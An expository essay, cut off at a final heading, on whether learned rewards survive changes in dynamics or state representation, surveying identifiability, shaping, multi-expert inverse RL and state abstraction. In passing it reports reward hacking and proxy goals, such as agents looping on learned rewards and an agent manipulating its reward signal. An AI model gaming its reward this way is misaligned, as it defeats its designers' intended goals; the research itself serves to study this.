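# Whether learned rewards and goals survive a change of state representation

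## What a reward is defined over, and what can change beneath it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers, and it serves as a formal stand-in for a goal. Every reward function takes as input some description of the situation, such as the pixels of a camera image, a list of measured features, symbols like "at the door", or a code that a neural network has learned.

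A reward function that works with one description of the state, in one environment, can give wrong numbers or none when the description or the environment changes. Machine-learning researchers have studied this problem with theorems and mostly small experiments. Some have a practical reason, since the floor under a robot, or its camera, may change after training. Others work on AI safety and worry about an agent whose model of the world improves after its designers have settled its goal.

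### The Markov decision process

The usual framework is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities (also called the dynamics), a reward function and a discount factor. One example is a small grid world with two rows of five cells. The agent, A, starts in the bottom left corner, and a coin, C, lies in the bottom right.

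```
.  .  .  .  .
A  .  .  .  C
```

A state here is the pair of the agent's cell and the coin's cell, so there are 10 × 10 = 100 states. The actions are left, right, up and down. The dynamics, written P(s′ | s, a), are the probabilities of moving from state s to state s′ under action a. Every move on this floor succeeds, except that a move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it was. The reward is 1 when the agent reaches the coin, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, here 0.9, shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward on the k-th move by γ^(k−1). Walking straight along the bottom takes four moves and earns 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, while a detour through the top row takes six moves and earns 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

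A policy is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The best policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. On this grid, the best policy is to go right along the bottom row.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter, explains that a state is "Markov" if it includes everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Within that limit, the designer can choose what the states are. They may be raw sensor readings or symbolic descriptions of the objects in a room, and the chapter describes such choices as "more art than science". So a reward's input is already something that a person chose or a training run produced.

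The reward can also attach to different parts of the process. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three forms: R(s) depends on the state alone, R(s, a) on the state and the action, and R(s, a, s′) on the state, the action and the state that results. *Reinforcement Learning* treats the last two as interchangeable. That is safe only while the dynamics hold still, because the conversion averages over them:

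R(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · R(s, a, s′), summed over all next states s′.

Stepping right from the cell beside the coin always succeeds, so R(s, a) for that step is 1. If the floor later becomes slippery and the step fails half of the time, a reward for arriving at the coin averages 0.5 per attempt. The stored R(s, a) is still 1, because it was based on the old floor, where the step always succeeded.

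### Where rewards come from

The oldest way to get a reward function is to write it by hand. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of an office robot that earns 1 for each empty can it collects and loses 3 whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. The chapter advises designers to reward the result they want rather than the means, because a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. A hand-written reward can also omit something the designer cares about. Arora and Doshi imagine one for two cars at a motorway merge, with +1 for actions that bring their speeds closer together and −1 for actions that do the opposite. It leaves out the safe distance between the cars, so the designer has to tune it.

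Inverse reinforcement learning can avoid the tuning by inferring a reward function from demonstrations, which it assumes are optimal. Ng and Russell set out this approach in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000. The learner has the MDP without its reward, plus a set of recorded trajectories, and it searches for the reward that best explains them. Often it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R = w₁φ₁ + … + wₖφₖ, so it only has to find the weights. Ng and Russell also noticed that many rewards explain the same behaviour, which is the central difficulty. For example, a reward of zero everywhere explains all behaviour because it makes every policy equally good.

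A reward function can also be learned from preferences. A person picks the better of two runs, and after many such choices an algorithm fits a reward function that tends to give the preferred runs higher total rewards. The usual assumption is that a person prefers run A to run B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))), where R(A) and R(B) are the runs' total rewards. Developers of language models train their reward models on such comparisons, with a question and an answer in place of a run.

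Demonstrations and comparisons both determine the reward only in the states they cover. If the coin lies in the bottom right corner throughout training, the agent can visit just 10 of the 100 states, and the data provide no information about the reward in the other 90.

### Four changes on the grid

The mildest change is to the dynamics. Suppose the middle cell of the bottom row develops a trapdoor that ends the episode half the time when the agent steps there. The states are the same and the coin still gives a reward of 1, but the value of the straight route falls from 0.73 to about 0.36. The six-move detour, with a value of 0.59, is now better. Re-optimisation, or training a new policy on the old reward, finds the detour.

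Features that always occurred together in training can also occur separately later. In training, the agent was "at the coin" whenever it was "in the bottom right corner". A reward function that gives 1 for reaching the coin therefore agrees with one that gives 1 for reaching the corner on all 10 training states, but the two disagree on 18 of the full 100 states. If the coin is moved to the middle of the top row, an agent with the coin reward goes up to get it, while an agent with the corner reward walks along the bottom and ignores it. The corner is then a proxy goal, which matches the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, took their test from a platform game with the same ambiguity. They attribute the problem to training data too limited to settle which goal the designers meant, so the learner adopts the simplest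 goal that fits.

The general name for this condition is underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions. The term also applies to training data that several goals fit equally well.

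D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar fault, in which the misleading feature really does help in training. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' own judgement, so a classifier that ignored them would have scored worse. Under underspecification, the right and wrong answers score equally well in training, as the coin and the corner do, and something arbitrary, such as the random starting point of training, determines which one the model learns.

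The variables that describe the world can change while the world stays the same. Suppose an engineer replaces the position sensor with one that counts columns from the right instead of the left. No information is lost, since each new reading corresponds to exactly one old reading. But a reward written as "agent in column 5, row 1" is now given in the bottom left corner, where the agent starts. A reward written as "the agent's cell equals the coin's cell" still works, because the new numbering changes both readings in the same way. The two rules were equivalent in training, but they give different rewards under the new sensor.

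If the engineer fits an overhead camera instead, neither rule has the inputs it needs. The engineer can fix this with a map φ that converts each new description x into the old one, making the new reward R′(x) = R(φ(x)). If φ is correct, the reward is preserved. The fix is harder when φ has to be learned from data, or when a detector must determine from pixels whether the agent has reached the coin.

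In the last kind of change, the new description merges or splits the old states, so no such one-to-one map exists. For example, a cheaper sensor might report the agent's column but not its row. Standing on the coin and standing in the cell above it then become a single state. The old reward function gives 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so any single reward for the merged state will be wrong for at least one of them. Merging states with equal rewards avoids this conflict but can still do harm. With the trapdoor in place, both cells of the middle column have reward 0, but an agent that cannot tell them apart cannot predict whether it is about to fall.

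Splitting raises a different problem, because the old rewards may not determine the new ones. Suppose a better sensor distinguishes gold coins from brass tokens, where the old one registered only "coin". If every coin in training happened to be gold, "1 for gold, 0 for brass" fits the data as well as the more obvious extension, which gives both the old value of 1. *How toy models of ontology changes can be misleading*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of an agent that values diamonds and has only encountered carbon-12. Carbon-13 diamonds might count as good, or carbon-13 could be as worthless as every other element, and both readings agree with everything in training. The post concludes that the question has no answer as it stands, and that any method that returns one implicitly adds an assumption.

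### Why reusing a reward differs from reusing a policy

Ng and Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes with approval. The trapdoor example shows why. The old policy is just "go right", without the reason for going right, so it leads the agent onto the trapdoor. The old reward still favors reaching the coin, by whatever route. Arora and Doshi similarly argue that even a small change in the noise of the dynamics will probably make a learned policy unusable, while the reward carries over. If the new environment has additional states, they expect the reward to need only an extension to cover them.

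This argument is good for changes in dynamics but much weaker for the other changes, where the problem is in the reward's own inputs. Extending the reward to new states is not routine when one of them is a brass token. A policy is also a function of the state description, so reversing the column count disrupts it as readily as it disrupts a badly written reward.

Reused policies and reused rewards also tend to fail differently. A reused policy keeps doing what it did before, often badly if the world has changed. A reused reward is used to train the agent again, and this training searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour in states where no data constrained the score. If the learned reward was for reaching the corner, retraining produces an agent that is very good at reaching the corner. Retraining also takes time in the new environment or a simulator of it, whereas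 a reused policy can run immediately.

### Ontological crises and their small counterparts

The most general form of the problem is the ontological crisis, which *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) defines for agents that plan with a model of their environment. This model is the agent's ontology, and the agent's goal may refer to states or objects within it. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined, in which case the agent cannot plan towards it until it is redefined in terms of the new model.

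De Blanc describes an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. The goal could instead be defined purely over the agent's own inputs, since the set of possible inputs stays the same however the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about effects in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

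Nobody can test proposals on the quantum case, if only because there is no agreed answer to check them against, but a small case can have one. De Blanc, who also offers a procedure for translating goals between models, considers an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The corridor turns out to have five places. Almost anyone would say that the agent should still go to the right-hand end, so a translation that sends it anywhere else needs justification.

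Small worlds also let experimenters compare an agent's reward with what its designers actually want. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) give each grid a reward that the agent receives and a hidden performance function that represents the designers' true aims. Outside a toy world, the designers have not written such a function down. Leike and colleagues add that simple grids limit confounding factors and can serve as minimal safety checks, since an algorithm that misbehaves on a ten-by-ten grid will probably misbehave in harder settings. However, good behaviour on a grid is weak evidence about anything larger.

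Similar reasoning lies behind tests with images. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation* starts from the question of what an AI trained on data about adults should do when it meets a child, and scales it down to a test for image classifiers. Armstrong and colleagues use the term "model splintering" for the broader problem of an environment changing so much that concepts stop applying. They count the resulting mismatch between training and test data as a distribution shift, which researchers can create in a laboratory.

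Simplifying the problem can also remove the information needed to solve it. The carbon-13 question has no answer for an agent that knows only that carbon-12 diamonds are good. The same post points out that if the agent were making diamonds as part of some larger goal, that goal could determine whether the isotope matters.

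## Theory: how far behaviour determines a reward that works elsewhere

A learner can easily exclude a reward of zero everywhere, even though it fits any behaviour. It is harder to exclude rewards that lead to exactly the demonstrated behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another. Theorists have worked out which rewards these are and which further observations would rule them out. They call this subject identifiability, meaning how far the available data narrow down the true reward.

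### Potential shaping

To speed up learning, designers often add bonus rewards, such as a small one for getting closer to the goal. A badly chosen bonus changes which policy is best. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites a simulated cyclist from 1998 that earned reward for moving towards its destination and learned to circle it forever.

Potential shaping is a way of adding bonuses without this side effect. The designer chooses any function Φ, called the potential, that gives a number to each state, and replaces the reward with

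R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Shaping adds the discounted potential of each state the agent enters and subtracts the potential of each state it leaves. Over a whole run, these terms cancel in pairs. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) to the discounted return, the second subtracts it, and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) remains, if the potential is zero once the episode is over. This changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this form always preserves the set of optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) builds on their proof and characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve that set.

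The same theorem limits what can be inferred about a reward from behaviour. An expert who maximises R and an expert who maximises R′ act identically, so no number of demonstrations in that environment can distinguish the two rewards. This is also true of the "entropy-regularised" expert that theorists often assume, who gets a small bonus for varying its actions and so takes every action sometimes and the better ones more often. An observer can infer from the frequencies how much better one action is than another in the same state. But shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same Φ(s), so the differences and the frequencies don't change.

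A three-state example shows how this can go wrong later. From state A, action x leads to B and action y leads to C, and the episode then ends. The true reward is 1 for being in C and 0 otherwise, with no discounting (γ = 1). Set Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = 0 and Φ(C) = 1, and store the result as one number per state and action:

| Situation | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Taking x in A | 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |
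| Taking y in A | 0 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Being in B | 0 | 0 |
| Being in C | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |

Under both rewards the best action is y. Suppose the effects of the two actions are swapped, so that x leads to C and y leads to B. An agent re-optimised on the true reward takes x and earns 1. An agent re-optimised on the shaped reward still takes y, because shaping moved the reward from reaching C to taking y, so it ends up in B and earns 0.

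The swap does this damage only because the learner stored the shaped reward per action. If it had stored the reward per transition, as "−1 for going from A to B, 0 for going from A to C", the agent would have switched to x. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that shaping a reward on transitions preserves all preferences between policies under any new dynamics, as long as the discount factor stays the same. Restricting the reward to a function of the state alone would also exclude the shaped reward in the table. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which researchers have tried in simulators, relies on that restriction.

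### How wrong a transferred reward can be

Storing a reward for each transition does not solve the problem, because behaviour does not determine those rewards. An expert's choice of action depends on them only through their average over the possible next states. Skalse and Abate call any change to R(s, a, s′) that preserves this average under the current dynamics S′-redistribution. They prove that an entropy-regularised expert's complete policy determines the reward up to shaping and S′-redistribution. The same holds for a "Boltzmann-rational" expert, whose probability of taking an action rises with the action's long-run value. A perfectly optimal expert's policy reveals less about the reward, since two rewards can have the same optimal policies but rank the others differently.

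This ambiguity doesn't matter if the environment stays the same, because all the rewards that fit a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised expert rank all policies in the same order there. To find out what happens in other environments, Skalse and Abate need a distance between reward functions, and they can't just compare the values, because shaping can make two equivalent rewards look very different. Their measure, STARC (standardised reward comparison), has three steps.

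1. Map all rewards that differ only by shaping and redistribution to a single representative. One suitable map replaces R(s, a, s′) with the average of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′) over the possible next states, where V(s) is the value of state s under some fixed policy.
2. Divide the representative by its length, so that multiplying a reward by a positive number makes no difference. (A representative of zero stays zero.)
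3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance ranges from 0, where the two rewards put all policies in the same order, to 1, where the standardised rewards point in opposite directions and so put policies in reverse order. It depends on the dynamics and the discount factor, so two rewards can be close in one environment and far apart in another. In the swapped-actions example, the distance between the true and shaped rewards is 0 before the swap and 1 after it.

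Skalse and Abate also show that the distance tracks the harm from optimising the wrong reward. Write J₁(π) for the expected total of reward R₁ under policy π. If R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂),

for some constant U. The left side is what a switch from π₁ to π₂ costs by the standard of R₁. A matching lower bound holds for the worst pair of policies, so a large distance means that a costly switch exists.

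Their main result on transfer applies when the learner cannot detect redistribution, which is true of all three kinds of expert. If the dynamics change by any amount in even one state, the rewards that fit the data always include two that are at distance 1 from each other in the new environment. The same is true for any change in the discount factor, provided the agent's actions have some effect on where it goes.

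Skalse and Abate illustrate the result with a slippery grid whose edges wrap around. An agent that moves right lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for landing in any of the three cells on the right and −1 for any of the three on the left. Another gives −1 for landing directly right and 2 for each diagonal on the right, with the signs reversed on the left. Under both, moving right yields an average reward of 1, moving left −1, and moving up or down 0, so an expert on the slippery floor behaves identically under either. On a dry floor, where the agent always lands in the cell it aims for, an expert moves right under the first reward and left under the second.

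The same trick works on a floor that is only slightly slippery. If each diagonal occurs once in 100 moves, the averages still match when the second reward gives 99 for it instead of 2.

A small change in the discount factor γ can have a similar effect. Suppose an agent can go from a start state to an end state either directly or through a middle state. The reward for entering the middle state is then raised by 900, and the reward for leaving it is lowered by 1,000. With γ = 0.9 the two changes cancel, since 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. With γ = 0.89 they add 10 to the detour's discounted return, which may be enough to make it the better route.

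The theorem concerns the worst reward that fits the data, but a learner with any preference for small or simple rewards is unlikely to return one that assigns 99 to a rare diagonal slip. Skalse and Abate note that guarantees could be better if the true reward is probably simple and the learner favours simple rewards, though such guarantees would come from an assumption about the reward rather than from the demonstrations.

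A related theorem shows that if the learner has the wrong model of the dynamics in which the expert acted, the learned reward is not guaranteed to produce the right policy in any environment, even the one where the expert gave the demonstrations.

### Two experts in different environments

More varied data can remove much of the ambiguity. In the three-state example, an expert who kept working after the swap would change from y to x, which the true reward explains and the stored shaped reward does not. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) determines when two such experts are enough.

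They start from a result that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch published in 2021. For an entropy-regularised expert with policy π, every reward of the following form fits the behaviour perfectly:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summed over all next states s′.

Here T gives the transition probabilities, λ is the weight of the bonus for varied actions, and v is any function that gives a number to each state. On a grid with 100 states and four actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers, and the expert's policy leaves 100 of them free, one for each state's value of v.

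A second expert with the same reward, acting under different dynamics or with a different discount factor, gives a second formula for the same r. Setting the two formulas equal produces a system of linear equations whose unknowns are the two value functions v¹ and v², or 2|S| numbers if there are |S| states. The coefficients form a matrix with one pair of blocks for each action a:

[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ ].

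Rolland and colleagues prove that the two experts' behaviour determines the reward up to an added constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The matrix cannot have full rank, because adding the same constant to every reward does not change behaviour in a process that never ends.

The condition was easy to meet in the paper's experiments. It held for all 100 sets of randomly generated transitions, with 18 states and five actions, and on a 100-cell grid where the two experts differed only in how often their moves went wrong, with noise levels of 0.2 and 0.4. Even two experts in the same environment can suffice if they have different discount factors, meaning that one is more patient than the other.

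However, if the state includes a variable that evolves on its own, such as the weather, the reward cannot be identified from any number of experts. A reward function that also favours sunshine leads to the same choices as one that does not, because nothing the agent does affects the sun. The two would lead to different choices in an environment where the agent could change the weather.

Rolland and colleagues therefore also study when two experts' behaviour is enough to predict optimal behaviour in a new environment, even if it does not fully identify the reward. Their second rank condition tests whether observing a third expert in the new environment would narrow down the reward any further. If it would not, every reward that fits the first two experts leads to the optimal policy there. On a windy grid with 400 states, observing four experts who had faced different distributions of wind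 directions was enough to predict optimal behaviour under any other distribution, although the reward remained ambiguous.

Restricting the form of the reward can also help identify it. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, productivity varied independently of the firm's choices, and the matrix had rank 552, but identifying the reward required rank 799. Given that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the learner could recover the three weights exactly.

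### When demonstrations are finite

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows the exact probability of every action in every state. A real learner sees a limited number of runs, so it can only look for a reward under which both experts are nearly optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a two-state example to show that the rank condition then doesn't guarantee that the learned reward will work elsewhere.

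The true reward in their example is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the agent's next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever it does. In the second, the probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. Since actions hardly matter in either environment, both experts behave almost at random, and they would behave almost identically if they wanted to avoid state 1. A learner could therefore return the true reward with its sign flipped, for which the first expert is exactly optimal and the second nearly optimal. Yet the rank condition holds for every β above zero. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in state 1 or leave, the flipped reward favours leaving.

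The rank condition either holds or fails, so it doesn't measure how much errors from finite data affect the learned reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with an angle between subspaces. For each environment, the reward changes that behaviour there cannot reveal form a subspace, like a plane through the origin. Observing two experts, one in each environment, leaves open only the changes that lie in both subspaces. The rank condition requires the subspaces to share only changes that add a constant to the reward. But if they nearly overlap in another direction, with only a small angle between them, a small error in the data can become a large error in the reward.

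Principal angles measure this overlap. The first is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constants, and the second, θ₂, shows how close they come to sharing anything more. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward, then a policy trained on that reward under any dynamics at all is within

ε = ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2))

of optimal for the true reward. The constants η and σ depend on the problem and on the form of the bonus for varied actions. Halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound. For the standard entropy bonus, the bound also grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), so it may be too loose to help in practice.

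Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ran a test on a windy grid, where one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. The learner received between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each. They then used the learned reward under a south wind, and on a calm grid where each action had another action's effect, much like the swapped actions above. With stronger winds, the experts' environments differed more and the reward transferred better to both new settings.

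Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned from a single expert transfers to environments that are close enough to the original. As I read them, this result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's, where closeness did not help, because the two allow rewards of different sizes. Misleading the learner on the slightly slippery floor took a reward of 99, and a less slippery floor would need a larger one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour restrict the learner to a bounded set of rewards, and their guarantee weakens with the square of the largest difference between any two rewards in that set.

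### Choosing where to watch the expert

If different environments reveal different parts of a reward, a learner that can get only a limited number of demonstrations should choose its environments carefully. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study a learner that can choose them in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They have in mind cases such as a robotics laboratory, where changing an object's friction or weight is easy but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time.

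The learner has a finite list of possible dynamics and a budget of n rounds. In each round it picks one item from the list and watches the expert act there. The algorithm has two phases:

1. In the warm-up, the learner goes through the list in turn, because it does not yet know enough to choose well. It then fits a first estimate of the reward.
2. In the active phase, it calculates for each item how sensitive the best policy there is to changes in the reward, and compares this with the information it already has. It picks the item with the most left to reveal, watches the expert, updates the estimate and repeats.

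Villin and colleagues prove that, after a long enough warm-up, the worst loss across the listed dynamics is at most proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. The length of the list affects the warm-up but not this rate. For dynamics outside the list, a further error can remain however many rounds are observed, because some parts of the reward may affect behaviour under those dynamics but not under any on the list.

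The practical gain depends on how varied the list is. Choosing brought no advantage when the environments had equivalent dynamics. In a set of 100 random mazes, active choice did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The paper's headline result of "up to five times fewer demonstrations" comes from this comparison, which used a version without the warm-up. The theorem does not cover that version. The full two-phase method caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The learner often chose mazes with no reachable goal, where an expert's random wandering shows that no reachable cell is worth more than another.

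The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features known to the learner. This assumption was mild in the experiments, because the features were simple indicators of states and actions. It is much stronger for a robot with a new camera, which may be unable to compute the old features from its images.

### When people reward the means

All of these results concern demonstrations, but learning from preferences can also build the old environment into the reward, in a different way. The usual method assumes that a person compares two short clips by adding up the reward in each. Marklund and colleagues consider a person who judges a clip by the reward within it plus the value of the state where it ends, meaning the future reward the person expects from there.

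They prove that if such a person compares single steps, and the data are unlimited and link all the states, the usual method learns the value function, up to an additive constant, instead of the reward. States that are only useful for reaching a goal are then rewarded as if they were goals. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

This mixture rewards the agent with a state's value again on every visit, unlike potential shaping, which subtracts a state's potential when the agent leaves, so that going round in circles earns nothing extra. Marklund and colleagues show the consequences in an environment with three states. The agent waits in a common state, passes through an instrumental state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal state with a reward of M and returns to the common state. It can also stay in the instrumental state indefinitely.

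Suppose M is 100 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. A full cycle then takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. If the learned reward for the instrumental state is 5 instead of −1, staying there earns 5 per step under the learned reward, while the cycle earns only about 1.03. The agent therefore stays there and receives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, has this effect once the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

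The theorem applies only to this example, but the paper cites a similar case in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed at the top, where the learned reward was high.

This failure can occur in an unchanged environment, and a change can make it worse because the value of a state depends on the dynamics that the person had in mind. On the coin grid, the middle cell of the bottom row was valuable because it was close to the coin. A reward function learned from forward-looking preferences would still reward that cell after the trapdoor appeared. Making the reward depend on the state alone would not prevent this, because the mistaken reward is already attached to a state.

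### A fixed set of states

Every theorem in this section keeps the states and actions the same and changes only the dynamics, the discount factor or the source of the data. The mathematics depends on keeping them the same. Rolland and colleagues can place two transition matrices side by side only because both use the same list of states, and STARC compares rewards defined on the same transitions.

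Even a perfectly identified reward only assigns values to the old states. An agent with a new camera still needs a way to map its observations to those states. If the old sensor could not distinguish gold coins from brass tokens, the reward has a single value for both, but the agent needs one for each. Demonstrations recorded with the old sensor cannot supply the second value, however many experts gave them.

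## Theory: when a reward survives merging or splitting states

A state abstraction is a map from many detailed states to fewer coarse ones, like the cheap sensor that reports the agent's column but not its row. To reuse an old reward after such a change, a designer has to give each merged state a single number. The obvious candidate is an average. Lehnert and Littman (2018), in *Transfer with Model Features in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward of a merged state z as

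r(z, a) = Σ ω(s) · r(s, a), summed over the old states s inside z.

The weights ω add up to 1 and can represent how often the agent is in each old state when it is in z. Lehnert and Littman prove that the merged reward is correct under every choice of weights only if, for each action, all the old states in z have the same reward. They put all the weight on each old state in turn, which forces the merged reward to equal that state's reward.

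### A merged state with no right value

Suppose for simplicity that the episode ends when the agent reaches the last column of the coin grid. In that column, the bottom cell, which holds the coin, is worth 1 and the cell above it is worth 0. Under the old policy, the agent usually walks along the bottom row, so it reaches the coin 80% of the time. The merged state is then worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 on average.

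Now the trapdoor opens in the bottom row. A new policy goes along the top and reaches the coin only 10% of the time, so the average drops to 0.1 and no fixed value is right for both policies.

The stored reward of 0.8 would pass any check of average reward on the old policy's data, so the error shows up only after re-optimisation. If a reliable prize of 0.5 is available elsewhere, an agent trained on the stored reward ignores the prize and heads for the last column, where it now earns 0.1 on average. Recomputing the average doesn't really help, because its weights depend on the policy, which depends on the reward.

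### A split state with too many

In the reverse case, a better sensor distinguishes two halves of a state for which the designer has only the stored value, 0.8. Suppose the engineer even knows that the old policy was in the first half 80% of the time. If the halves are worth x and y, all that follows is 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.8, which has infinitely many solutions. Here are three of them:

| First half (x) | Second half (y) | Average, old policy (80% in first half) | Average, new policy (10% in first half) |
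|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.975 |

By default, an engineer gets the middle row from the formula R′(x) = R(φ(x)), which copies the old value to both halves of the split state. That is correct only if the designers were indifferent between the two halves. The gold and brass coins are a worse case, because brass had a weight of zero in training, so its value could be anything.

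### Merging that loses nothing

Equal rewards are necessary for a safe merger but not sufficient, as the two cells of the trapdoor column showed. Bisimulation adds the missing condition. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action,

1. they give the same reward, and
2. they have the same probability of leading into each cluster of bisimilar states.

A simple procedure finds the clusters, even though their definition looks circular. Suppose an agent on a 3 × 3 grid earns 1 for stepping right from the centre column into the right column. The procedure starts with all nine cells in one cluster. Stepping right earns a reward only from the centre cells, so they split off. A step right from the left column leads into the centre cluster, but a step right from the right column does not, so those two columns separate as well. The procedure stops there with three clusters, one per column, and an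 agent that knows only its column can still predict every reward.

*An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Ravindran, 2004) uses homomorphisms of Markov decision processes, which map one whole process to another and can translate actions as well as states. In a corridor with a coin in the middle, the two end cells are not bisimilar, because "right" leads towards the coin from one and into a wall from the other. A homomorphism can match them by also swapping left and right in one half of the corridor. If f translates states and g translates actions, the reward carries over as R(s, a) = R′(f(s), g(s, a)), and transition probabilities must match in the same way.

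Exact matches are rare outside toy problems. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore study four ways of merging nearly identical states, and prove limits on how much worse the resulting behaviour can be. A related bound comes from Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. For any policy that treats merged states alike, the error in a state's predicted value is at most

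(ε_r + γ ε_p ‖v‖) / (1 − γ).

Here ε_r is the largest error in the one-step reward, ε_p is the largest error in predicting the next merged state, and ‖v‖ is the length of the vector of merged values. Suppose the transitions match perfectly and γ is 0.9. Merging states with rewards of 1 and 0.99 and storing 0.995 gives ε_r = 0.005, so values are off by at most 0.05. If the rewards are 1 and 0 and the stored reward is 0.5, the bound allows an error of 5 when the highest possible value is 10, which is too loose to be useful.

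### Successor features

Some methods store predictions that an agent can reuse when its reward changes. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, r = φ · w. The successor features ψ of an action are the expected discounted totals of each feature if the agent takes that action and then follows a given policy. The value of the action is then ψ · w. In the paper's example, an animal stops being hungry and becomes thirsty, so w changes, and the same ψ immediately gives the new values.

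On the coin grid, the discounted total of the feature "reached the coin" is 0.73 for the straight route and 0.59 for the detour. If the coin becomes three times as valuable, the agent multiplies both totals by three. If the trapdoor opens instead, the stored total for the straight route is still 0.73, so the agent walks onto the trapdoor. The reward weights are still correct, but the totals were computed with the trapdoor closed. Barreto and colleagues assume fixed dynamics for this reason. They also assume that every new reward uses the same features, and *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a predefined set of features can miss important aspects of the environment. For example, if no feature distinguishes gold from brass, no choice of weights can make the agent prefer gold.

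Successor features also depend on the policy, which limits them even when only the reward changes. Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, moved the goal around the four corners of a 10 × 10 grid every 100 episodes. An agent that kept its successor features needed an average of 34.5 steps per episode, against 99.5 for an ordinary value-learning agent. But that agent went back to mostly random exploration each time the goal moved. In another run, with a constant, lower rate of exploration, it learned the first goal but hit the 200-step limit when the goal moved, because its successor features still described a policy for reaching the old corner.

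Larger modern versions have the same weakness. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a behaviour foundation model as one that gives near-optimal policies for any reward in one given dynamical system, with little or no extra computation. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on rooms whose doors were in different places. The model averaged over the layouts, and its policy was suboptimal in all of them, including those it had trained on. To address this, they added a second network that infers the current dynamics from a short recording without rewards and passes the result to the model. This gave up to twice the returns of the baselines, and it also worked in layouts that were not in the training data.

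### Reward-predictive representations

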